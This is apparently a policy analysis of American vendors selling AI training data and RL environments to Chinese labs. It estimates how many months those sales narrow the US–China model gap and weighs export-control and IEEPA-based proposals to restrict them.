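In RL, a model learns from a task only if some of its attempts go better than others, and every attempt uses chip time. Kourabi and Patel note that harder tasks generally need more attempts because the model succeeds less often. A lab therefore needs to add both tasks and chips to get the full value of either.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 hard tasks, a grader that marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and a model that passes 2% of the time. The lab has enough computing for 64,000 attempts, or 64 per task. The chance of at least one success at a given task is

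1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

so the model can learn from about 726 of the tasks. The table shows what the lab gains by doubling its tasks, its computing or both.

| What the lab doubles | Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 | 726 |
| tasks only | 2,000 | 32 | 64,000 | 952 |
| computing only | 1,000 | 128 | 128,000 | 925 |
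| both | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 | 1,451 |

Twice as many tasks on the same chips give the model only 31% more to learn from. The lab would also soon reach a limit, because at a 2% success rate, 64,000 attempts produce about 1,280 successes. The model can't succeed at more tasks than that, even if the lab buys a million.

Well-chosen tasks can save computing, though. If the model passes each of another 1,000 tasks 20% of the time, eight attempts at each will produce both passes and failures on 83% of them. The lab then gets 832 useful tasks from 8,000 attempts, with an eighth of the computing that produced the earlier 726. The real saving is smaller, because a model has less to learn from a task it already passes fairly often.

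Training on the tasks can cost more than buying them. Mechanize estimates that computing costs $2,400 per task, so a lab would spend $4.8 million to train on 2,000 tasks that it had bought for at most $4 million. But training can be much cheaper. Surge improved Kimi K2.7 Code with 1,700 tasks, 64 chips and about eight attempts per task. If each chip cost $3 an hour, that run would have had to last more than two years to cost $2,400 per task. Any large Chinese lab can spare 64 chips, so a shortage of computing wouldn't stop it from benefiting from one dataset of this size. The shortage would become a serious obstacle if the lab tried to use fifty such datasets.

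### How much computing goes on post-training

In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. They thought Google had used proportionally even less for Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch, so a low ratio is not limited to labs that are short of chips.

The 5% figure is some of the best evidence for the bottleneck premise. Qwen used about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, so it could have doubled its post-training by giving up a twentieth of its pretraining. A lab that doesn't make that trade is probably short of something other than chips, such as good tasks or the software to run them at scale. Kourabi and Patel expected successful Chinese data vendors to "drastically accelerate" the move towards RL, "compute permitting".

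By August at least one Chinese lab had turned to post-training to improve its model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its release notes, *GLM-5.3*, attribute every gain to post-training, including a 50% improvement on its own coding test. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) describes the release as a bet that intensive post-training could substitute for a larger model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* places the model roughly at the frontier on tests of agentic coding, although it has only about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

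Z.ai doesn't seem to have published how much computing power this took, and no recent public estimate exists for other Chinese labs. The 5% figure is almost a year old and may be far too low for a company that now relies on post-training for a whole release.

GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly new training material can reach a released model. It came out only about two months after GLM-5.2, which was released in June. A lab that keeps its old base model can use new data without waiting for another pretraining run. OpenAI did this for much longer, building o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, and Kourabi and Patel credit post-training with 18 months of OpenAI's progress.

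It is not known whether purchased data contributed to GLM-5.3. In a blog post quoted by Constellation Research, Z.ai said it had moved its RL environments towards "real units of expert work". Vendors sell environments of that kind, and SemiAnalysis had already named Z.ai as a customer of Surge. But GLM-5.3's main gains were in coding and cybersecurity, where Z.ai's own engineers could write many of the tasks.

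### Whether chips or data hold Chinese labs back

Chinese labs have far fewer chips than their American rivals. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The capacity the world adds each quarter is doubling every nine months, so the absolute difference will keep growing if those proportions hold.

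Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. Chinese labs can copy new methods, but American labs can copy theirs too, and a lab that copies a method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it. Copying model outputs helps the weaker side more and might make up for a severalfold shortage, though probably not a tenfold one. By the same reasoning, a dataset that both sides can buy does little to offset an advantage in chips.

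People at Chinese labs complain about both shortages. Lambert's hosts criticised the quality of local data, and the purchasing manager who spoke to Z Finance said the richest labs had money for advanced chips but struggled to get them. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI identifies as Z.ai's chief executive, has said the gap with the United States may be widening. The chip shortage could soon get worse, because The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports a new American clampdown.

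A chip shortage probably hurts RL less than it hurts pretraining. Wu and colleagues think that Chinese labs often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely pretrain large models on them, though some labs do use them to post-train large models. Much of RL consists of running the model to produce attempts, which is close to what these chips already do when they run models for customers.

Ready-made data can also save computing power. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more of it on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Forbes reported that purchased datasets reduce the time labs spend testing training approaches. If so, the datasets free some of that computing power for other work. A lab with few chips would value this more than a lab with plenty.

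The bottleneck premise is therefore partly true. Chips probably limit how fast a Chinese lab can improve overall, but the Qwen figure suggests that a shortage of good tasks was limiting RL at the start of 2026. More tasks would have helped then, but they will help less as labs use up their spare capacity for RL, unless the new tasks are good enough that models learn more from each attempt.

### Three months behind or seven

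The size of the gap depends heavily on who measures it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind by this measure.

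About seven weeks before, Epoch AI had published an estimate twice as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on an index of cybersecurity skills. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

The most obvious reason for the difference is that Raschka's index covers many skills, while Barry's covers one at which Chinese models are relatively weak. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a gap of about seven months in understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Even within cybersecurity, the gap depends on the test. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder reports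 that on one of the institute's tests, a set of 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier.

The size of the gap also depends on the date of the comparison. Barry's comparison came out on 16 October, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. By Raschka's method, Kimi was 64 days behind on the day of that release and 93 days behind a month later, because a gap measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

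Two general indexes can also disagree about the same model. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pseudonymous author's preliminary calculation put the same model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Epoch's index has no hand-picked weights. It assumes that a model with ability c will score roughly

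1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

on a benchmark of difficulty d, where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Kimi K3 did well in coding, but on research-level mathematics it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model, and a broader index picks up weaknesses of that kind.

On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. Epoch AI also compared all Chinese models with American ones since 2023 and found an average gap of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The two comparisons cover different periods and different models, since Chinese labs keep some of their models closed.

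Public tests may overstate the abilities of Chinese models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests, whose questions anyone can see, and eight to ten months on private ones. One explanation, from Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, is that developers can raise a public score by training on RL environments that closely imitate the test. Vendors sell such environments, so purchases could shorten the published gap more than they improve a model's usefulness to a bank or a software company.

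All these comparisons use public release dates, but American labs often finish models well before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, while the public got Fable 5, a related model with a similar score, only in June. Chinese labs may also hold models back, but if American labs hold theirs back for longer, release dates understate the gap between the labs.

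Amazon can buy from every American data vendor and has plenty of chips, but its open-weight model, Ergo, trailed the frontier by 177 days on 3 December, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have designed Ergo to be cheap rather than to compete at the frontier. Even so, Ergo's lag suggests that data and chips together don't guarantee a place near the top, and that Moonshot has strengths that neither explains.

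### An estimate of the months saved

The months that the sales save can be written as a product of three numbers:

months saved = T × U × D

T is the number of months a lab would need to replace the purchased data. U is the share of the data's value that the lab couldn't get in the meantime from copied answers, public datasets or data it already owned. D is the share of the gap that depends on expert data. The result is how much longer the gap would be if the sales had never happened. American labs have their own expert data either way, so a gap that stays at four months could have been four and a half without the sales.

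| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: months needed to replace the data | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| U: share not otherwise obtainable | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| D: share of the gap that depends on such data | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| **Months saved** | **0.025 (less than a day)** | **0.5 (15 days)** | **3.4** |

The values of T come from estimates of replacement time for a large Chinese company. Two months is the low end for larger coding jobs, five months suits a mix of coding, office work and Chinese professional subjects, and nine months is the midpoint for American law, tax and banking.

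There is less evidence for U. A lab can copy most ordinary worked answers from a stronger model, but it can't copy a tested rubric or a working environment in the same way. The low case assumes the lab bought mainly worked answers, and the high case assumes mainly rubrics and environments. The documented sale to Alibaba was of environments, which would justify a figure above 50% if they contained tasks that Alibaba couldn't generate by machine.

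D is the hardest of the three to estimate. It could be as low as 5% if the tenfold difference in computing accounts for nearly everything. Some of the rest comes from sources that vendors don't sell. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by running RL directly on their users' feedback, which a Chinese lab can't buy. But GLM-5.3 moved close to the frontier in coding through post-training alone, so D could be large if expert tasks drove that improvement. At the middle figure of 20%, expert data matters a good deal, but most of the gap still comes from chips, training methods, machine-made tasks and user feedback.

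D also has the largest effect on the answer. Starting from the middle case and changing one number at a time gives these ranges:

- T from 2 to 9 months: 0.2 to 0.9 months saved
- U from 25% to 75%: 0.25 to 0.75 months saved
- D from 5% to 50%: 0.125 to 1.25 months saved

Better information about D would therefore improve the estimate more than better information about the vendors' sales. Chinese labs already judge each supplier by comparing a model's scores with and without that supplier's data. They could convert the difference into months of progress, but they have no reason to publish the result.

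The high case is less plausible than it looks in the table, because its assumptions conflict. T is nine months only if the lab mainly buys data on subjects such as American tax law, while D is 50% only if the data affects a large part of what the indexes measure, which is mostly coding and agent tasks. Consistent assumptions give smaller savings. For coding data, T might be 4 months, U 75% and D 50%, saving 1.5 months. For American professional data, T might be 12 months, U 75% and D 10%, saving 0.9 months. The saving would exceed about a month and a half only if the estimated replacement times are too short, or if purchased coding data is much harder to replace than it appears.

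Two weeks could also be too high, because a lab can write tasks while it pretrains its next model. If pretraining takes three months and writing its own dataset takes four, writing the dataset delays the release by only one month. Buying the data would save more time for a lab like Z.ai that releases new models every couple of months without pretraining, because it would need the tasks almost immediately.

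A proven dataset also helps a lab find bugs in its own training software, which the formula leaves out. A lab with little RL experience could save weeks this way, but only once. By late 2026 the leading Chinese labs had released several models trained with RL, so most of them have probably already had this benefit, either from a purchased dataset or from their own work.

Published scores can't confirm or refute the middle estimate. If 8 points on Epoch's index correspond to four months, half a month corresponds to one point, which is much smaller than the margin of error on a single model. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 but says the true figure could be between about 148 and 159. Even the high case of 3.4 months, or roughly 7 points, would fit inside that range. A critic could therefore cite the same scores to argue that the sales have helped China catch up as a vendor could to argue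 that they have made no difference.

### A one-off gain or a faster pace

A lasting increase in a lab's rate of improvement can eventually close more of the gap than a one-time saving of half a month. Suppose a Chinese lab is four months behind and otherwise keeps pace with the frontier. If purchased data brings all its releases forward by half a month, the gap falls to 3.5 months and stays there. If the lab instead learns something that makes it improve 5% faster from then on, the gap shrinks by 0.05 months every month. It then takes ten months for the gap to fall to 3.5 months, but after three years it is only 2.2 months.

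Buying data every quarter doesn't turn the first kind of gain into the second. A lab that always receives its data five months early stays five months early. The gain doesn't grow to ten months in the second year, because by then the lab would have had its own version of the first year's data even without the sales. The gain lasts as long as the purchases continue. If they stop, it fades slowly over the following months, because labs reuse old environments to train new models, as Kourabi and Patel point out.

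A lasting increase in pace would have to come from what the lab's staff learn, and they learn much more from long custom projects than from finished datasets. If custom work turned out to be a large part of the trade, the half-month estimate would leave out the most important effect. Even a 2% increase in pace would shorten the gap by more than half a month after about two years.

Analysts disagree about whether Chinese labs are gaining ground. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the model that opened each new era of AI. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, the first major reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2, the models that opened the era of capable agents in late 2025. On this evidence, copying a breakthrough is taking much less time.

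Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) points the same way. Mozilla measured the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a person would need. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, which were about 4.4 months behind. Being 4.4 months behind amounts to 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 doublings. Open models make up 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 doublings a month, so at those rates they would draw level in

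0.8 / 0.075 ≈ 11 months

Few such trends in AI hold for long, and scaling01 found no sign of convergence on Epoch's index. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, compared with about 16 for Z.ai and 14 each for Moonshot and OpenAI. At those rates, the Chinese labs were keeping up with OpenAI but falling further behind Anthropic. scaling01 also estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview 8.6 months after its announcement in April, a longer gap than any measured by looking back from Kimi K3.

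If Chinese labs are gaining ground, purchased data is only one possible cause. They also scaled up RL, copied American models' outputs and hired back experienced researchers during the same period. A lab following a rival also has an easier job, because it already knows which methods work.

### What Chinese revenue does for American labs

Sales to China also bring in money that American vendors could use to serve American labs better. If that speeds up progress at the frontier, the sales both narrow the gap and widen it a little.

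The effect is clearest with an off-the-shelf dataset. A vendor might spend $3 million making one and recover that by selling copies to American labs for $1.5 million each. Selling another copy to a Chinese lab would then bring in $1.5 million more at almost no extra cost, enough to pay for half of another such dataset. If the vendor makes the new dataset for the American market, American labs have more to choose from than they would without the Chinese sale.

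Across the whole trade, the gain to American labs is small. If Chinese labs really spend $500 million a year with American vendors and the vendors keep a third of it, as Mercor does, the vendors have about $165 million to invest. If five leading American labs each spend $1 billion a year on data, that would add about 3% to their supply. If a fifth of progress depends on such data, American labs would move 0.7% faster, or gain about two and a half days a year. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the vendors spend all the money on data for American customers and that the extra data is as useful as the existing data.

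Vendors can also get money elsewhere. Kourabi and Patel write that vendors' revenue comes mostly from Western labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They believe Anthropic encourages many small vendors partly because investors then help pay for the data. A vendor with strong American customers could probably raise $28 million, about 1% of Mercor's expected annual revenue, without selling to China. Chinese revenue matters more to a smaller company like AfterQuery, but American labs could replace a single small vendor fairly easily.

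Chinese contracts can also slow vendors' work for American labs. Reviewers who can oversee quality are scarce, and one who spends a month on a custom project for Alibaba isn't available to OpenAI that month. A vendor can hire more, but new reviewers take time to become good at the job. Once the first customer has paid for a finished dataset, reselling it takes almost none of the reviewers' time, so off-the-shelf sales are the most likely to help American labs.

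## What a restriction on sales would change

Critics who say the sales help Chinese labs catch up usually want the sales to stop. If the purchases bring those labs about half a month closer to the frontier, a ban that nobody evaded would set them back by about that much. A real ban would probably set them back less, since they could buy data from other countries and make more themselves. Over several years, a ban could even help them by sending their orders and feedback to Chinese vendors.

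### Which sales the law already covers

American law already restricts some sales of data to China. Under the Justice Department's Data Security Program, a broker that sells Americans' genetic data or location records in bulk to a Chinese company risks civil penalties and criminal charges. The program is based on Executive Order 14117, which President Biden signed in February 2024, and the department had written the detailed rules by April 2025.

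But the programme covers personal data, and the lawyer's rubric for the supply contract isn't about any real person. Dagher points to 28 CFR 202.249, which excludes "data that does not relate to an individual", even when it is a trade secret. The programme could still cover a medical dataset made from thousands of real patients' records, but not one made from invented cases.

Export controls are the other possible tool. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology, and defines technology as the information needed to develop, make or use a product. Published information is exempt, so anyone may send PRBench to China. Unpublished contract questions are unlikely to count as controlled technology either, because they don't explain how to make a product.

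In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Hovde (2025) concludes that much of the trade is outside BIS's authority. Hovde expects exceptions as the data becomes more advanced, because some datasets may contain know-how that the export rules already control. An engineer's worked answers about making advanced chips would be one example.

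Hovde adds that the software tools vendors sell alongside their data could also fall under BIS's authority. That could matter for RL environments, which consist largely of software. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Z.ai is on Commerce's Entity List under its older name, Zhipu. American companies generally need a licence to send even ordinary software to a listed company, unless the software is public. If Surge did sell environments to Z.ai, as SemiAnalysis believed, the sale may already have required a licence. BIS could test this reading without a new law.

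In early December, vendors still acted as if the trade was generally legal. Mercor openly confirmed that it has Chinese clients, and Fenkell described Scale AI's refusal to serve Chinese labs as a company policy that had cost it revenue.

### The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026

BIS did tighten its controls on Chinese AI developers in November, but the new rule is about chips. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as stopping companies from getting around existing limits by renting American computing power in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, sets out the main changes:

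- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China.
- Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip made for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.
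- BIS removed most of a January 2025 rule on the spread of AI technology, including its export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The latest rule change moves away from controlling anything like data. Two months after Dagher proposed restricting the data used to train models, BIS formally dropped its control category for trained models, which it had not enforced since May 2025.

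A lab could use the data it buys without exceeding the limit on remote computing. "Significant" means more than 12 million points on BIS's scale of chip performance. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Surge trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 64 H200 chips, which score the same as H100s and together use about a twelfth of the limit. A Chinese lab could still rent that much abroad, unless the data centre's other Chinese customers had already used up the limit.

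Large training runs will be harder to arrange, and a lab with fewer chips has less use for purchased data. But The Information reports that American AI companies are also clamping down on Chinese labs, and a lab that can no longer copy American models' answers has more need to buy data. If the clampdown on copying raised the share of purchased data that a lab couldn't get elsewhere from a half to three-quarters, the middle estimate of what the sales are worth would rise from 15 days to about 23.

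### Dagher's proposal to extend the data programme

Dagher wants the White House to add AI training data to the Data Security Program. The proposal has four main parts:

1. The president would sign an order declaring the supply of AI development services to China and other "countries of concern" a national emergency. The legal basis would be the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which also supports the existing programme.
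2. The Justice Department would list the kinds of data covered, from experts' written reasoning to RL environments, and the Chinese developers covered. It would update both lists over time.
3. Vendors could not sell directly to a listed developer. Before selling to anyone else, they would have to find out who owns the customer and what the data will train, and they would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs.
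4. Environments and datasets open to the general public would stay exempt.

The last part is meant to protect the rule in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the spread of information, and the Berman Amendment bars presidents from using IEEPA to regulate "informational materials" such as books and films. Dagher therefore proposes regulating the service of making data to a customer's specifications and leaving publications alone.

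This answer works well for custom projects but much less well for off-the-shelf datasets. A vendor that studies a lab's failures and writes 300 new tasks is providing a service, while one that sells the same finished files to five buyers looks more like a publisher. Treasury's sanctions rules have long limited the exemption to works that already exist when the parties make their deal, which would help the seller of a finished dataset.

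The Justice Department could reply that its current programme treats the exemption as covering expressive works, not technical or functional data. Software that grades a model's spreadsheet is functional, but the lawyer's rewritten answer to the small business is a piece of writing that a court might well protect. The legal case for a ban is therefore weakest for worked answers, which are also the data a lab can most easily replace by copying a strong model's answers.

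Dagher argues that a restriction would be enforceable because a data vendor has only a handful of large buyers and knows who they are, while a company serving millions of people can't easily check them all. Dagher also expects help from whistleblowers, who can receive 10 to 30% of the penalty in an IEEPA case, or $1 million to $3 million if a vendor pays $10 million. The vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors who could report them.

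The first point is strong for direct sales. The second is weaker than it seems, because freelancers who write tasks through an online platform often don't know who the customer is. The useful witnesses would be the vendor's salespeople and project managers, and there are far fewer of them.

Indirect sales would be harder to stop. On 31 May, the Commerce Department had to clarify that American companies need a licence to sell high-end chips to Chinese firms' subsidiaries outside China. FDD, a Washington think tank, infers in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that companies may have sold an unknown number of chips this way for more than a year. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore could buy data just as easily. Data would also be easier to smuggle than chips, which have to be moved one by one, because every lab in China could use copies of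 a single leaked dataset.

A middleman can pass a finished dataset on to a restricted lab, but custom work is harder to disguise. The vendor decides what to write next by studying where the buyer's model fails, and it would be difficult to do that for a year without noticing whose model it was.

Dagher accepts that some data will reach China anyway, but argues that raising Beijing's costs is still better than having no rule. Similarly, smuggling isn't a reason to export the best chips freely. The argument is reasonable, but the benefit depends on how much costs rise, and they would rise very little for a lab with another good supplier.

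### McCaul's demand and other pressure on vendors

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, told the New York Post in August that data vendors should give up their Chinese work if they want government contracts (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). This would be simpler than a ban. He objected specifically to helping companies that the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies, so a restriction based on his objection would not cover labs that aren't on the Pentagon's list.

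McCaul's demand could work on Mercor, which reportedly won a US government contract in July (观察者网). *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the campaign as a sign of American anxiety and stresses how little of one vendor's revenue came from China. But a vendor that earns so little there would lose little by leaving. A company that earns $50 million a year from Chinese labs and has no large federal contract would have good reason to ignore the demand.

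American labs could make the same demand with much more leverage. Mercor's Chinese sales may be worth about $28 million a year. If a lab that spends $1 billion a year on data moved 3% of that budget away from Mercor, the company would lose $30 million a year. Even without a federal rule, the labs could also protect the data they order by limiting its reuse in their contracts.

Scale AI wants refusal to become the standard for companies that serve national security customers. Fenkell writes that Scale has held this position from its earliest days, although it worked for ByteDance until 2024. A ban would take some Chinese revenue from Scale's rivals and none from Scale.

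Political attention grew during the autumn. On 26 October, the conservative site Townhall published *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026), which covers a study the site calls the "CASE report". Christensen summarises the study as a warning that the sales endanger national security and American technological leadership. McCaul raised the same concern, but it doesn't establish how much a ban would slow a Chinese lab down.

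In their November report on Chinese models, which followed a seven-month investigation, the House committees criticised the data sales in their findings, but none of the five headings in their recommendations mentions data vendors. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes several of the 12 recommendations, such as building an American open-weight alternative and keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work. These measures would reduce the use of Chinese models in the United States but would not affect the data used to train them.

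### Whether Chinese labs could buy elsewhere

Export control officials use a standard test, called foreign availability, to judge whether a restriction can work. An item counts as available if the target country makes it or can get it from a non-American source, at comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. The test suits sales of feedback data well because availability differs so much from one kind of data to another.

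| Kind of data | Available without American vendors? | Comparable quality? | Likely effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and small program repairs | yes, machines can generate it in large quantities | yes | almost none |
| Larger coding jobs | yes, from labs' own engineers and Chinese vendors | probably, within a few months | a short delay |
| Simulated office work | partly | unproven | a delay of some months in this skill |
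| American law, tax and banking | in small amounts, from experts hired abroad | probably worse at first | the longest delay, in a narrow field |
| Custom projects run by people who have served American labs | rarely | probably not | slower learning about how to make data |

Appen is the clearest non-American alternative, since it is Australian and already sells to Chinese labs. Hovde also expects Indian companies to meet much of the growing demand for specialised data. A Chinese lab could therefore buy from non-American vendors, but the work might not be as good as Mercor's. A vendor that is good at ranking chatbot answers may not be good at building a simulated law firm, which is a very different job.

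A ban achieves very little where a foreign vendor can match the quality of the restricted data. The middle estimate of a half-month delay assumes that a lab needs five months to replace the data. If the lab could get equivalent data from a vendor in Sydney or Bangalore after one month, the ban would delay it by about three days.

American vendors could also move some of their work abroad. According to Hovde, Sapien started in Canada, has its headquarters in San Francisco and employs labellers around the world, particularly in China. A company organised like this could sign its Chinese contracts through a foreign subsidiary unless the rule covered those too. If the rule applied only to vendors, ByteDance could keep hiring American freelance lawyers through other platforms. Extending it to the lawyers would require the Justice Department to police thousands of people working a few hours a week.

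The SCALE Act, which the House Select Committee on China supports, would limit chip exports according to China's own production capacity. A rule on data sales could work the same way. It would leave ordinary coding tasks unrestricted, because Alibaba can generate 800,000 of them, and restrict data in fields where Chinese labs have few experts. The rule would need regular revision, since a Chinese vendor might enter one of those fields within a year.

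### A protected market for Chinese vendors

A ban would also give Chinese data companies customers who now buy from American ones. Chip controls offer a precedent. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times that of a year earlier, as Chinese companies looked for alternatives to Nvidia. Pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips also contributed to that growth.

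Chinese chipmakers' sales grew much faster than their technology improved. Epoch AI's study of job advertisements suggested that Chinese labs still rarely pretrain large models on domestic chips, and the chipmakers still depend on imported machinery. So the chip controls gave these companies a protected market but also held them back.

A ban on data sales would create the protected market without the second effect. A data vendor needs experts, reviewers, software and some computing power, and China can supply most of these itself. Mercor became one of the largest American vendors within about three years, and UniPat produced thousands of professional cases in its first year. Chinese data companies could therefore catch up with their American rivals much sooner than Chinese chipmakers can.

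A ban would help Chinese vendors more by bringing them customer feedback than by raising their revenue. If half of the $100 million to $500 million that Chinese labs may spend with American vendors went to Chinese ones, their revenue would rise by $50 million to $250 million a year. By comparison, UniPat was reportedly raising $300 million in a single funding round. Investors can less easily provide customers who say which tasks worked, and Mercor improved through this kind of feedback.

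That could eventually cancel out the delay. Suppose a ban lengthens the gap by half a month, but better local vendors let Chinese labs improve faster by a fraction g. The benefit of the ban is gone after

0.5 / g months

That takes 25 months if g is 2%, and more than eight years if g is 0.5%. If a fifth of a lab's progress depends on expert data, then for the lab to progress 2% faster, its data would have to become about 10% more effective than it would have been without the ban. That seems possible, but nobody has evidence on how much a protected market would improve Chinese data.

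Hovde worries about the same outcome from the American side. Successful data companies attract partners who bring them more data, so an early lead can grow. If Chinese companies dominated the market, the United States would know less about how others train their models. Hovde considers giving up control of the market as dangerous as losing access to data from certain regions or for certain uses of AI. He would encourage deals with most foreign partners but keep firm limits on Chinese involvement in the most sensitive work.

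But China already protects its vendors to some extent. Hovde reports that the government offers data companies cheap loans and office space, and that Chinese AI firms sometimes have to use data processed in mainland China. With the expansion of the official labelling programme to 39 cities, these companies would grow even if American sales continued, so only the additional growth caused by a ban should count against it.

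Beijing may also restrict data going the other way. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of their key training data out of China. Dagher takes this as a sign that China, too, sees training data as a strategic asset. It could equally reflect Beijing's general habit of keeping technology and specialists in China, and the consultation may never lead to a rule. Dagher's interpretation is also hard to reconcile with Dagher's view that China's data industry is underdeveloped, because Beijing would have little reason to restrict data that foreigners didn't want.

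### What American companies would lose

Lost revenue is the weakest objection to a restriction for the American industry as a whole. Mercor would lose 1 or 2% of its sales, less than it now gains in a typical month. AfterQuery could lose $50 million a year or more, which would be serious for a young company. American labs would lose any benefit from vendors investing their profits from Chinese sales, but that is worth at most two or three days of progress a year.

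The loss to American vendors matters more where labs can easily buy similar data from other countries. If Alibaba replaces an American coding dataset with an Australian one, the American vendor loses the sale and Alibaba is barely delayed. If a lab can't find anyone else to teach its model American tax law, the vendor still loses the sale, but the restriction at least delays the lab somewhat.

### Where a narrow rule would have most effect

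Long custom projects are the best target for a narrow rule. They teach a lab's staff how to turn a model's failures into new tasks, which could speed up work on every later model. Few non-American vendors have comparable experience. Dagher's legal argument also fits these projects best because they are plainly services. The rule should cover paid advice too, since a vendor's employees could otherwise explain the same methods in meetings.

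If a Chinese lab sent an American vendor 50 contract questions its model got wrong, the rule would stop the vendor from writing 300 tasks to fix those mistakes, and from discussing the results and writing more. The lab could still buy 2,000 contract tasks from the vendor's catalogue.

Vendors would have an incentive to disguise custom work as catalogue sales. A vendor could study the lab's 50 failures, write the 300 tasks, and add them to its catalogue a week before the lab bought them. The rule would therefore have to treat a sale as custom work, however the invoice described it, if the vendor received information about how the buyer's model performed or if the two companies' staff worked together on what to make next.

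Data on dangerous subjects deserves separate treatment, because even a short delay can matter there. According to an American AI developer cited by the House committees, Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model from five months earlier. Tencent's request for training data included cybersecurity. A licence requirement should cover both finished and custom datasets of tasks that teach a model to attack computer systems or handle dangerous biology. Some of this material may already fall under export controls, and requiring a licence under those controls would be easier than under a new IEEPA order.

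A rule this narrow would not affect most of the documented trade. Unless Mercor built Alibaba's software-engineering environments to order, it could keep selling them, and Chinese models would improve about as much next year as they would without the rule. The rule would mainly affect business that vendors may be about to develop, such as custom projects run from Mercor's planned office in Asia.
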